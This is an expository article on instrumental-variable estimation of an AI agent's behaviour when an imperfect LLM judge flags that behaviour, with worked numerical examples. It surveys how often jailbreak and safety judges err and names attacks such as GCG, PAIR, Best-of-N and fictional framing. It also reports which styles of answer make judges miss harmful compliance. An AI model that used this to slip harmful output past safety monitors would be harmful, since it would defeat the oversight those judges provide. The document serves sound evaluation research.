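# Estimating the effect of an AI behaviour scored by an imperfect automated judge: what instrumental variables can and cannot identify

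## The behaviour, the judge's flag and the effect to be estimated

Instrumental-variable estimation is a statistical method for measuring the effect of one thing on another when nobody can assign the cause at random and hidden factors influence both. In the usual example, from labour economics, people who went to college earn more than people who did not, but they also differ in ambition, family money and much else that surveys miss, so the wage gap reflects these differences as well as the effect of college. The method uses a third variable, the instrument, which influences the cause and affects the outcome only through it. Growing up near a college is a well-known candidate because it makes attendance cheaper and, if the economists who use it are right, has no other effect on wages.

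The same kind of question comes up in evaluating AI systems. An AI agent is a language model that works through tools such as web search or a code interpreter, and its operator may want to know whether relying on a tool's output makes the agent more likely to break a company policy. Nobody can switch this reliance on and off, and hard tasks may make both the reliance and the violations more likely. The record of the cause is also unreliable, a problem economists know from surveys. Whether the agent relied on the tool is a matter of interpretation, and over thousands of runs the interpreting usually falls to another language model, which makes mistakes. Econometricians have studied this combination, a yes/no cause that is both mismeasured and related to hidden factors that also affect the outcome. *On Mis-measured Binary Regressors* (DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno, 2015) showed that the first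 published solution was wrong.

### What an LLM judge does

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another system. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes the set-up as a powerful model paired with judging instructions in its prompt. *Model Grading* documents how the graders work in Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The grading model receives a question, an answer and a criterion, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a grade of C (correct) or I (incorrect), which a text pattern then extracts. Where a behaviour has no right answer for each item, as with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the evaluator can write the criterion into the instructions instead.

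Safety judges work the same way. The judge in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) returns a single word, YES for a harmless answer and NO for a harmful one. The judge in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) has a much longer prompt that covers an agent's whole trace, the step-by-step record of its run. Anthropic has used a judge model to score transcripts in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Judges often run with some randomness in their output, and UK AISI warns that grades for borderline answers can change from one run to the next.

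The judge flag, T, equals 1 if the judge reports the behaviour in a run and 0 if it does not. The true behaviour, T*, equals 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. Misclassification is a mismatch between T and T*. The false-positive rate, a0, is the share of runs without the behaviour that the judge flags. The false-negative rate, a1, is the share of runs with the behaviour that the judge does not flag.

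Both rates are conditional on the truth, and they are easy to confuse with rates conditional on the flag. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2020), in *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor*, mention two survey findings that show the difference. In one, 49.0% of households that received food stamps did not report them, which is a false-negative rate. In the other, only 66.4% of the people who reported a professional degree in the 1990 US census had one. That figure is conditional on the report, and it would rise if such degrees became more common, even if people with and without degrees remained as likely to report one as before.

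Work on this problem commonly assumes that a0 + a1 is below 1. If the sum equals 1, the flag carries no information about the behaviour, and if it is above 1, an evaluator would do better by reversing every verdict.

### The running example

Suppose an agent handles customer requests and can call a search tool. The outcome, Y, is whether the run ends in a policy violation. An ordinary program determines this by checking the run against written rules, without using the judge's output. The behaviour, T*, is whether the agent actually relied on what the tool returned.

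An agent can call a tool without relying on it. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, describe an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a photograph. It wrote code that only reloaded the same photograph, and then answered. A model with no tools got the answer right at the first try. The log of the agent's run contains a tool call that contributed nothing. Across the paper's benchmarks, 93.2% of the problems that one agent solved with tools were also solved by at least one of two tool-free set-ups. For the other agent, the figure was 96.0%.

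A single run cannot settle whether an agent relied on a tool's output, because that requires a comparison with what the agent would have done without it. Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, studied written procedures ("skills") that an agent receives alongside its task. They counted an agent as relying on a procedure if its answer changed when they removed the procedure and held everything else fixed. Applied to tools, this definition sets T* = 1 if the agent would have acted differently without the tool's output. Anyone who reads only one transcript, whether a human or an LLM judge, has to guess what the agent would have done without the output. In the paper's logic experiments, an LLM judge identified the relying runs no better than chance.

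Experimenters can sometimes detect reliance on a tool by planting false content in its output. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what tools returned and checked whether the false content appeared in the final answer. On average over 14 models, it appeared 68.0% of the time for plausible errors in web search and 35.5% of the time for milder errors in a code executor. A simple rule could score the arithmetic, but they too used a judge model for the search answers. In ordinary use, a correct tool result and the agent's own knowledge often lead to the same answer, so the answer doesn't show whether the agent relied on the tool.

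Half the tasks are hard. U equals 1 for a hard task and 0 for an easy one, and we assume that no record of U exists. This hidden difficulty is a realistic concern. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance varies substantially between queries even with the same prompt. Yang and colleagues found that agents adopted false search results more often for fast-changing facts than for facts that never change, which suggests that models rely more on search results when they know less.

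The instrument, Z, is a line in the prompt that encourages the agent to use its tools. A coin toss decides for each run whether the line appears. All runs with the line form one arm and all runs without it form the other. Without the line, the chance of reliance is 0.1 on an easy task and 0.5 on a hard one; with it, 0.5 and 0.9. The chance of a violation is

0.10 + 0.20 T* + 0.40 U.

These numbers are invented, and round so that a reader can check everything by hand. With 1,000 runs in each arm, the expected counts are as follows.

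| Arm | Task | Agent relied? | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | Easy | No | 450 | 45 |
| Without the line | Easy | Yes | 50 | 15 |
| Without the line | Hard | No | 250 | 125 |
| Without the line | Hard | Yes | 250 | 175 |
| With the line | Easy | No | 250 | 25 |
| With the line | Easy | Yes | 250 | 75 |
| With the line | Hard | No | 50 | 25 |
| With the line | Hard | Yes | 450 | 315 |

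The true effect is the difference in violation rate between runs that differ only in reliance. Reliance raises that rate from 0.10 to 0.30 on easy tasks and from 0.50 to 0.70 on hard tasks, so the effect is 0.20 for both.

Now suppose that the evaluator has a perfect judge, so that T always equals T*, but still has no record of difficulty. Comparing the 1,000 runs with reliance to the 1,000 without would overstate the effect of reliance. The relying runs contain 580 violations and the others 220, a gap of 0.36 in the violation rate, but reliance accounts for only 0.20 of that. Difficulty accounts for the other 0.16, because 70% of the relying runs were on hard tasks, against 30% of the others, and a hard task adds 0.40 to the chance of a violation whatever the agent does (0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16). Comparing runs within a single arm is slightly worse, since the gap there is 0.39.

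Econometricians say in such a case that the behaviour is endogenous, meaning that it is related to unmeasured causes of the outcome. An exogenous behaviour has no such relation, and for it the simple comparison would be right. The usual way to write this down is

Y = c + β T* + ε,

where β is the effect, c is a constant and ε gathers up everything else that moves the outcome. In the example ε averages +0.08 over the relying runs and −0.08 over the others, and the distance between those averages is the surplus 0.16. Better judging cannot shrink it, since the judge in this calculation was already perfect.

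The coin toss can. It gives both arms the same half-and-half mix of easy and hard tasks, so a difference between the arms cannot come from difficulty. There are 440 violations with the line and 360 without, an outcome difference of 0.08. There are 700 relying runs with the line and 300 without, and this difference in the rate of the true behaviour, 0.40, is known as the first stage. If the extra violations came about only through the extra reliance, then

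effect = outcome difference / first stage = 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.20.

This ratio is the Wald estimate. It works because ε has the same average in both arms and drops out when one arm's average outcome is subtracted from the other's, which leaves β times the first stage. (The effect here is the same on every task. If it varied, the ratio would be an average over some tasks and not others.)

DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno use an example with the same structure. An experimenter offers job training to randomly chosen workers. Some decline the offer, and some workers without an offer find training elsewhere. More motivated workers may be more likely to get training and would have earned more even without it. The experimenter knows who trained only from workers' reports, which contain errors. The offer corresponds to the prompt line, actual training to reliance, motivation to hidden difficulty, and the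 worker's report to the judge's flag.

### Two conditions on the instrument

An instrument has to move the true behaviour, or the Wald estimate divides by zero. It must also meet the textbook condition of having no direct effect on the outcome, which here means that the line may change the violation rate only by changing reliance. Assigning the line by coin toss makes it independent of difficulty but does not guarantee this condition, because the line could still affect violations in other ways once it is in the prompt. For example, an agent with the line might send more search queries, and a query that contains a customer's address could break the policy even if the agent never used the reply. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that any change to a prompt combines the intended change with the effects of its particular wording. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) describes how researchers used rainfall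 as an instrument for the effect of war on a country's progress, until later work cast doubt on it because rain affects progress directly.

With an imperfect judge there is a separate condition, which concerns the measurement: given the true behaviour, the instrument must have no effect on the judge's error rates. In symbols,

P(T = 1 | T*, Z) = P(T = 1 | T*),

so that a0 and a1 are the same in both arms. The line is of course allowed to change how often the judge raises a flag, because it changes how often the agent relies on the tool. It must not change how the judge treats a relying run, or a non-relying one.

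An instrument can meet either condition and fail the other. Kasahara and Shimotsu observe that researchers choose instruments for their relation to the cause and the outcome, and often treat the effect on misreporting as secondary. In their food-stamp example, whether a state fingerprints applicants affects how burdensome it is to join the programme, and some studies use such policies as instruments for participation. But being fingerprinted is memorable, so recipients in states that require it may be less likely to forget the programme when surveyed. The policy would then change the false-negative rate even if it had no direct effect on anyone's health.

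The prompt line could easily do something similar. It might make the agent write "according to the search results" more often, whether or not the results mattered. A judge that goes by such phrases would then miss fewer runs with real reliance in the arm with the prompt line, but wrongly flag more runs without it.

Non-differential error is another assumption, about the judge alone. It means that once the true behaviour and the instrument are known, the judge's verdict gives no further information about the outcome. The assumption fails if a violation in the transcript makes the judge more likely to flag the behaviour, or if the judge simply errs more often on hard tasks. Among runs without reliance, the violation rate is 0.10 on easy tasks and 0.50 on hard ones, so if false flags are concentrated on hard tasks, violations will be more common in the wrongly flagged runs than in the correctly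 unflagged ones. This can happen even if the judge's error rates are the same in both arms.

### What "identified" means, and why this error is not ordinary noise

An effect is identified if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. Suppose that a judge flags 40% of a very large number of runs. The agent might rely on the tool in half of the runs, with a judge that misses one in five of these and never raises a false flag (0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40). Or the agent might rely on the tool in only a quarter of the runs, with a judge that flags all of these and wrongly flags one in five of the rest (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40). More flags from the same judge would not distinguish the two cases, so flags alone do not identify the rate of reliance. To prove in the same way that an effect is not identified, one finds two values of the effect that, with suitable values of the other unknowns,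 give the same distribution of observed data.

For many measurements, textbooks treat the error as classical, meaning unrelated to the true value, like that of a kitchen scale that reads a little high or low at random whatever is on it. DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno note that when a continuous cause in a linear model is measured with classical error, a single valid instrument is enough to identify its effect, whether or not the cause is endogenous.

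A 0/1 variable can never have classical error. If the true value is 1, the only possible mistake is to record 0, an error of −1. If the true value is 0, the only possible mistake is to record 1, an error of +1. The average of T − T* is therefore −a1 among runs with the behaviour and +a0 among runs without it, and where a share p of all runs has the behaviour,

Cov(T − T*, T*) = −(a0 + a1) p (1 − p).

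As long as some runs have the behaviour and some do not, the error of any judge that makes mistakes is negatively correlated with the true behaviour. This holds even when the mistakes balance. If a judge errs one time in ten in each direction on the 2,000 runs above, it misses 100 relying runs and wrongly flags 100 others. The total number of flags is correct at 1,000, but the errors are still negatively correlated with true reliance. Using an instrument does not solve this. Anything that raises true reliance also gives the judge more chances to miss and fewer chances to raise a false flag, so the measured first stage is smaller than the real one. An instrument can remove the bias from endogeneity, but by itself it leaves the bias from the judge's errors.

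### Cases at the edge of the definitions

If the question is whether runs in which the agent calls the search tool end in more violations, the log shows exactly which runs those are. No run is misclassified, so T equals T*, and what remains is an ordinary instrumental-variable problem, since difficulty may still drive both the calls and the violations. Logged calls are a poor measure of reliance, however. An agent cannot rely on output it never requested, so the log has no false negatives, but every idle call, where the agent doesn't rely on the output, is a false positive. A line that encourages tool use will tend to produce more idle calls, which raises the false-positive rate in one arm and breaks the condition on the judge's errors.

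When a user attempts a jailbreak, by writing a message meant to get a model past its safety training, the behaviour is what the model does in reply, not the attempt. Anthropic's list of what its testing tool Petri looks for includes "cooperation with harmful requests", and the judge prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* includes an instruction not to flag safe refusals. A judge that flags every transcript containing an attempt produces a false positive wherever the model refused. The attempt is a feature of the task. Like difficulty, it can influence both the model's behaviour and the outcome, and if nobody records it, it is part of what makes the behaviour endogenous. A randomised line in the model's instructions could not serve as an instrument for an opening message that the user had already written.

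Most statistical work on LLM judges deals with yet another case, in which the flag is the outcome. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge's verdicts to estimate the share of a model's answers that are correct. It applies an older formula from disease screening, which converts the share that the judge accepts into the true share, given the judge's two error rates. It estimates those rates from a set of answers that humans have also graded. The true share is not a causal effect, so estimating it needs no instrument.

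Comparing models takes more care. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) finds that when a judge's error rates differ between two models, a correction that assumes equal rates can give an apparently confident result that the better model is worse. A prompt line that changes the judge's error rates causes the same problem, but in the behaviour flag rather than the outcome. In the running example, a program determines the violations, so Y does not have this problem. If the same judge decided both whether the agent relied on the tool and whether it broke the policy, both measurements would contain errors, quite possibly in the same runs, and the evaluator could no longer assume non-differential error.

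## How often safety judges err, and what their errors depend on

The condition on measurement requires the judge's error rates, a0 and a1, to be the same with and without the prompt line. Most of the evidence on whether real judges come close to this comes from jailbreak tests, in which researchers send a model harmful requests, often reworded or wrapped in added text (the attack), and people label whether each answer complied. Here T* is the human label and T is a judge's verdict on the same answer. An evaluator could randomise the attack, the language of the request or its grammatical tense, just as they randomise the prompt line in the running example, so it matters whether a0 and a1 change with them.

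Compliance is probably easier to judge than reliance on a tool, because it is visible in the answer. Hu and colleagues found that a judge identified reliance no better than chance, which means its a0 + a1 was about 1. Most judges of compliance have a lower sum.

### Error rates against human labels

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested a judge that combines three graders, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The first scores how far an answer complies, the second scores whether it addresses what the attacker asked for, and the third scores how much of a list of harmful details it contains. The judge flags an answer as compliant only if all three scores pass their thresholds, so one would expect few false flags and many misses. Staff of FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the leaderboard, labelled 600 answers from four models. The judge wrongly flagged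 8 of the 354 answers that had not complied and missed 58 of the 246 that had.

Both rates are probably somewhat too low. The team relabelled only the 84 answers on which the judge and the first human label disagreed, which could remove errors but not reveal new ones. Relabelling lowered the miss rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. Also, for the two models that gave in most often, the sample contained equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers. In a test where flags are rarer, unflagged answers carry more weight and the miss rate is higher.

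Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges on the same 596 answers, each labelled by three people. One judge was a classifier trained for this task by the makers of HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The other three were small, older chat models given a short instruction to answer yes or no. The classifier rarely missed a compliant answer but also flagged many that were not compliant, while the chat models missed between 35% and 94% of the compliant ones. Gao did not tune the instruction, so some of those misses may come from its wording.

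*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge answers in English and Hausa, and two experts labelled 270 of them. The reported false-positive rate of 3.7% and false-negative rate of 9.6% are both shares of all 270 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 10 of the roughly 75 safe answers and missed 26 of the roughly 195 unsafe ones, so its error rate was about 13% in each group.

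*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports the closest agreement with people. Mu ran several published judging methods on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into sub-questions, finds the sentences that answer each one and scores them separately. The JailbreakBench method, which asks for a single overall verdict, made about three times as many errors of each kind as JADES on the harder of two test sets, which excluded plain refusals. Since both methods used the same model, the difference comes from the judging procedure.

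| Judge | Source | Answers | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three graders on GPT-5.4-mini | Timm and colleagues | 600 | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | Gao | 596 | 16% | 2.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Gao | 596 | 13% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gao | 596 | 0.9% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Said and Sani | 270 | 13% | 13% |
| JADES on Qwen3.8-27B | Mu | 330 | 3.9% | 8.2% |
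| JailbreakBench method on Qwen3.8-27B | Mu | 330 | 12% | 25% |

Several of these rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. In every row a0 + a1 is below 1, so all these flags carry some information. On Mu's other test set, which has 400 answers, JADES had rates of 5.8% and 9.5%. That set came from the makers of JADES, which could have helped it, but JADES also did best on the harder set, which came from the makers of a rival judge. Mu's rates pool all the attacks in each set, so a judge with low average rates could still err more on one attack than on another.

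### "A Coin Flip for Safety"

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a judge's errors change with the answers it scores. Developers usually check a judge once, on a fixed set of answers, and others then apply it to new attacks and models. The paper distinguishes three ways the new answers can differ from the old. Attacks can distort the text a model produces (attack shift), models write differently from one another (model shift), and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than others (data shift).

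The team used five methods to try 100 HarmBench requests on four models under attack, which they call victims: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3-32B. Direct prompting repeats the request unchanged. GCG searches for a string of characters to append to the request, and GCG-REINFORCE does the same using a judge's scores to guide the search. PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. Best-of-N makes small random changes to the request's characters and tries again, up to 10,000 times.

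That produced too many answers to label by hand, so a first judge, StrongREJECT, scored them all and people labelled only answers it flagged. The team labelled 2,370 answers and paid workers to label another 4,272. Labels ran from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or above counted as harmful. The team rechecked 90 of the workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them.

Of the 6,642 labelled answers, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the first judge's flags were right. (The paper attaches 78% to the harmful answers and 22% to the harmless ones, but its own counts, and its remark that answers become fewer from score 1 to score 5, show that the percentages are swapped.)

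This 22% is the judge's precision, the share of its flags that were right, like the census figure for professional degrees. It doesn't measure how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged ones, and it isn't the false-positive rate. If real compliance is rare, a modest false-positive rate is enough to produce the paper's figure. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 answers comply, and that a judge correctly flags all 100 and wrongly flags 3.6% of the rest. Of its 456 flags, 22% are right.

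The same arithmetic makes one of the paper's main findings harder to interpret. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate by the judge's count, but the lowest after the team multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack. The judge may err more often on answers that Best-of-N produces. But precision would also be low if the judge erred at the usual rate and Best-of-N produced thousands of answers with few real successes. Only the first explanation would mean that a0 depends on the attack.

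A second part of the study avoids this problem. The team tested four other judges (Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3) on 2,746 of the labelled answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of attack and victim. In a balanced set,

accuracy = ½(1 − a0) + ½(1 − a1) = 1 − (a0 + a1)/2,

and how common compliance is no longer matters. On answers to direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for Gemma-3-27B. Its a0 + a1 was therefore 1.10 for the first victim, which is worse than guessing, and 0.84 for the second. With some 137 answers per pairing on average, that gap is only about twice its standard error, and it is one gap among many, so it shouldn't carry much weight alone. But accuracy averaged over the judges also differed considerably between attacks and between kinds of harm, and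 was slightly lower for the smaller victims.

A different threshold would not have fixed the judges' errors. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a harmful answer scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, and guessing would give 0.5. Averaging the judges' scores also helped little, because the judges tended to fail on the same answers.

The 50% accuracy behind the title's coin flip comes from an unusually hard selection of answers. StrongREJECT had already misjudged every harmless answer in it as harmful, and the selection leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of an attack's output. The HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of Gao's 596 answers, so 50% should not be taken as the accuracy of judges in general. The comparison shows how much the same classifier's error rates can change with the mix of answers.

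### Do the errors move with the model, the attack or the language?

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, shows the largest differences in judge error between models. It compares human labels of answers from five victim models with the verdicts of two judges, Llama Guard and one of OpenAI's small GPT models. It reports agreement rates, false-positive rates and Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance), but no counts. All the figures are consistent with samples of 149 answers per victim model, and the counts this implies also give the false-negative rates.

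| Victim | Answers people called harmless | Llama Guard, a0 | Llama Guard, a1 | GPT judge, a0 | GPT judge, a1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15 | 60% | 19% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 56% | 19% | 11% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 2% | 9% | 2% | 74% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 45 | 18% | 24% | 13% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11 | 0% | 22% | 18% | 8% |

Few of the answers were harmless, so the false-positive rates are imprecise. Llama Guard's 60% rate has a 95% interval of about 36% to 80%, but the interval for its rate on Llama-3.1-8B's answers is near zero to 13%, so chance does not explain the difference. Each false-negative rate is based on more than 100 answers, and the GPT judge's rate ranges from 8% to 96% depending on which model's answers it grades. If an evaluator used that judge to compare two of these models, the result would mostly reflect differences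 in the judge's error rate.

The judge used by Timm and colleagues missed 24.7% of compliant answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% of those from Grok 4.3. Its false-positive rates were 4.6% and 3.0%, respectively. Its miss rate varied more by subject, from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33.3% for biology, than by model.

Said and Sani suspected that their Gemini judge was lenient towards Gemini models. On a subset of 150 answers, it rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers as safe, while a GPT-4o judge rated 18% as safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers as safe. Because both judges are language models, we can't tell from this comparison which one was wrong about Gemini.

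*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on attacks. Eight graders sorted the same answers, 900 from each of two victim models across nine families of attack, into four classes: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. For the first victim, the share of answers classed as compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8% across graders. For the second, the grader Llama-3.1-8B never used the compliance label, yet it agreed with the study's reference grader on 78% of answers, because most were plain refusals that both labelled as such. The graders differed much less over which answers were refusals.

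The small graders erred systematically, labelling compliant answers as evasion, the adjacent class. Bin Safi traces this to the grading instructions, which describe evasion as deflecting into fiction, roleplay or educational overviews without harmful detail. Some attacks ask for these styles, and the answers then also contain the harmful detail. For the first victim model, the reference grader found 26 compliant answers to attacks with a fictional frame. Two of the small graders labelled none of them compliant, while the larger gpt-oss-20b labelled all 26 compliant.

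A single grader's miss rate also depended on the attack. Across both victims, Qwen3-8B missed 9 of 30 compliant answers when the attack opened with examples of a model complying, and 176 of 250 for all the other attacks together. If an evaluator randomised between these kinds of attack and used Qwen3-8B as the judge, a1 would be around 30% in one arm and 70% in the other. These figures treat Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels, not a person's, as correct, and Gemini seems to be too strict itself. In a smaller sample of answers from the first victim, people found 27.1% compliant and Gemini 16.5%. Qwen3-8B therefore missed many answers that even a strict grader counted as compliant.

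There is less evidence on how errors depend on language. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, checked a GPT-4o judge against people on 300 answers in ten languages. The judge was harsher than the people, with a discrepancy of 4.6%, but that figure doesn't separate safe answers marked unsafe from unsafe answers marked safe. For languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese, people labelled machine translations, so the human labels are least certain in the languages where the judge is most likely to make mistakes.

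A judge's errors also depend on its prompt. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests language models on human rights, compared four judges with human labels. Three of them missed violations more often than they raised false flags. For one of these, Fanar, misses outnumbered false flags by between fourteen and twenty to one, but adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the ratio to about five to one. ChatGPT raised false flags more often than it missed violations, and the examples narrowed that imbalance too. Fanar also refused to grade some answers, disproportionately those with violations, so whether a score is missing depends on the behaviour being measured.

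### How an instrument becomes tied to the judge's errors

An evaluator normally keeps the judge and its instructions the same in both arms, and adding a line to the prompt changes an agent's output less than replacing the agent would. The differences between victims in *MultiBreak* are therefore a poor guide to the size of the problem in the running example. But even one line could change a0 and a1 in at least three ways.

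The judge's error rates can depend on the prompt most directly if the judge reads the line that encourages the agent to use its tools. A judge that receives the whole transcript sees whether the line is there, and may reasonably take it as evidence of reliance. The agent relies on the tool in 30% of runs without the line and 70% with it. Suppose that one transcript in five is ambiguous, both when the agent relied on the tool and when it didn't, and that the judge gets the rest right. To be right as often as possible, it should answer "no" to the ambiguous transcripts without the line and "yes" to those with it. Then the false positive rate a0 is 0 and the false negative rate a1 is 0.20 without the line, and with it a0 is 0.20 and a1 is 0.

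This judge is right in 94% of runs. A judge that ignored the line and always answered "no" when in doubt would be right in only 90%, but its error rates would be the same in both arms. An evaluator who chose the judge that agreed more often with human labels would pick the first one, which breaks the condition.

Studies differ in what they show the judge. Song and colleagues define their judge as reading both the attack and the answer, whereas the methods that Mu compared receive only the plain request and the answer. Neither study graded the same answers both ways. Doing so would isolate the prompt's direct effect on the verdict, because only the prompt shown to the judge would change. Hiding the line from the judge prevents it from affecting the verdict directly.

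Hiding the prompt from the judge does not help if the added line changes how the agent writes. The fictional frames in Bin Safi's study have this effect, since they show up in the answer itself. Gao isolated the effect of style by adding harmless framing text around harmful answers without changing the answers. This reversed between 57% and 100% of the chat models' correct flags but only 3.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. The judge that goes by phrases like "according to the search results" is also affected. If the agent writes them in 70% of relying runs and 10% of other runs without the line, and in 90% and 30% with it, then the judge's miss rate a1 falls from 0.30 to 0.10 and its false-positive rate a0 rises from 0.10 to 0.30.

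The remaining way the line can change the judge's miss rate, a1, is by changing which tasks the relying runs come from. This requires neither a visible prompt nor a change of style. Some tasks are harder to judge than others, as the misses on biology and cyberattacks suggest. Hard tasks account for 250 of the 300 relying runs without the line (83%) and 450 of the 700 with it (64%). Suppose the judge misses reliance in 10% of relying runs on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, whatever the prompt. It then misses 80 of the 300 relying runs without the line and 160 of the 700 with it, so a1 is 0.27 without the line and 0.23 with it. The coin toss balances the mix of tasks across all runs in the two arms, but cannot balance it among the runs in which the agent relied on the tool.

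## What judge errors do to ordinary estimates

The Wald estimate divides the difference in outcomes between arms by the difference in how often the behaviour occurs. An evaluator who sees only the judge's flags has to use flag rates in the denominator instead. The resulting bias depends mainly on whether the judge's error rates are the same in both arms, and the arithmetic is simplest when they are.

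### The same error rates in both arms

In either arm, the judge flags a share a0 of the runs without the behaviour and a share 1 − a1 of the runs with it. The flag rate is therefore

P(T = 1 | Z) = a0 P(T* = 0 | Z) + (1 − a1) P(T* = 1 | Z)

= a0 + (1 − a0 − a1) P(T* = 1 | Z).

Subtracting one arm's flag rate from the other's removes the first a0, which leaves

measured first stage = (1 − a0 − a1) × true first stage.

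The outcome difference stays as it was, because the judge plays no part in recording the violations. A smaller denominator under the same numerator gives a larger ratio:

Wald estimate = true effect / (1 − a0 − a1).

Suppose that in both arms the judge wrongly flags one in ten runs without reliance (a0 = 0.10) and misses one in five runs with it (a1 = 0.20). The true reliance rates of 0.30 and 0.70 become flag rates of 0.31 and 0.59. The measured first stage is then 0.28 instead of 0.40, and the Wald estimate is 0.08 / 0.28 = 0.286 instead of the true effect of 0.20. More runs would not remove this error, because the estimate converges to 0.286.

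Only the sum of the two error rates matters here. A judge that never raised a false flag but missed 30% of relying runs would give the same estimate of 0.286. The three-grader judge behind FAR.AI's leaderboard had error rates totalling about 0.26, so using its flags in this way would inflate an effect by about 35%. For JADES, the most accurate of the jailbreak judges described above, the inflation would be about 14%. For Qwen2.5-7B, which missed most compliant answers, the estimate would be about six times the true effect.

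DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno derive the same formula and note that the inflation does not depend on whether the behaviour is endogenous. Jiang and Ding (2019), in *Measurement errors in the binary instrumental variable model*, prove it for a yes/no outcome without assuming the effect is the same for everyone.

The evaluator can still bound the true effect without knowing a0 and a1. Every flag rate lies between a0 and 1 − a1, so in the example a0 is at most 0.31 and a1 is at most 0.41. Then 1 − a0 − a1 is at least 0.28, and the true effect lies between 0.08 and 0.286. The lower limit is the outcome difference, which would equal the effect if the line had raised reliance from 0% to 100%.

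Jiang and Ding get narrower limits by also using the relation between recorded treatment and outcome. In one of their examples, a trial randomly assigned patients with a suspected ruptured aneurysm to one of two kinds of repair, but some patients received the other kind. The Wald estimate of the effect on deaths within 30 days was 0.131. If the records of which repair patients received contained errors at the same rates in both arms, the effect could be as low as 0.074, ignoring sampling error.

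### Why a simple comparison shrinks

Misclassification has the opposite effect on a simple comparison of flagged and unflagged runs. DiTraglia and Garcia-Jimeno credit Aigner's *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation* (1973) with the first analysis of this bias for an exogenous behaviour. Aigner also proposed a correction that uses outside information about the errors.

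We can isolate the shrinkage by changing the running example so that the agent relies on the tool equally often on easy and hard tasks, which makes reliance exogenous. The violation rate is 0.50 in runs where the agent relies on the tool and 0.30 in the others. With a perfect judge, the simple comparison of these rates gives the right answer, 0.20.

With the imperfect judge, 900 of the 2,000 runs carry a flag, and 800 of those are relying runs. The 1,100 unflagged runs include the 200 relying runs that the judge missed. Each group is a mixture, so their violation rates move towards each other, to 0.478 and 0.336. The gap is 0.141. In general,

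gap = true effect × [P(T* = 1 | T = 1) − P(T* = 1 | T = 0)].

The rates in the bracket are conditional on the flag, so they change with how common the behaviour is. If the agent relied on the tool in only 5% of runs, the same judge would flag 270 of 2,000 runs, 80 of them correctly. The gap would fall to 0.057, a little more than a quarter of the true effect. The inflation of the Wald estimate would stay the same, because it depends only on rates conditional on the truth.

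In the original example, hard tasks produce both more reliance and more violations, so difficulty raises the gap in a simple comparison from the true effect of 0.20 to 0.36. The judge's errors then shrink it to 0.255, provided they are unrelated to difficulty once reliance is known. A somewhat worse judge would shrink it to exactly 0.20, and improving that judge would move the estimate away from the truth.

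### Error rates that differ between the arms

Let p1 be the true reliance rate with the line, and let Δa0 and Δa1 be the changes that the line makes to the judge's two error rates. If a0 and a1 now stand for the rates without the line,

measured first stage = (1 − a0 − a1) × true first stage + (1 − p1) Δa0 − p1 Δa1.

For the judge above, the measured first stage is 0.28 + 0.30 Δa0 − 0.70 Δa1. A line that makes the judge more likely to flag raises a0 and lowers a1, and both changes enlarge the measured first stage. If a0 rises to 0.30 and a1 falls to 0.05, the flag rate with the line is 0.755, the measured first stage is 0.445 and the Wald estimate is 0.18. This estimate understates the effect, whereas the same judge with constant error rates would have led the evaluator to overstate it.

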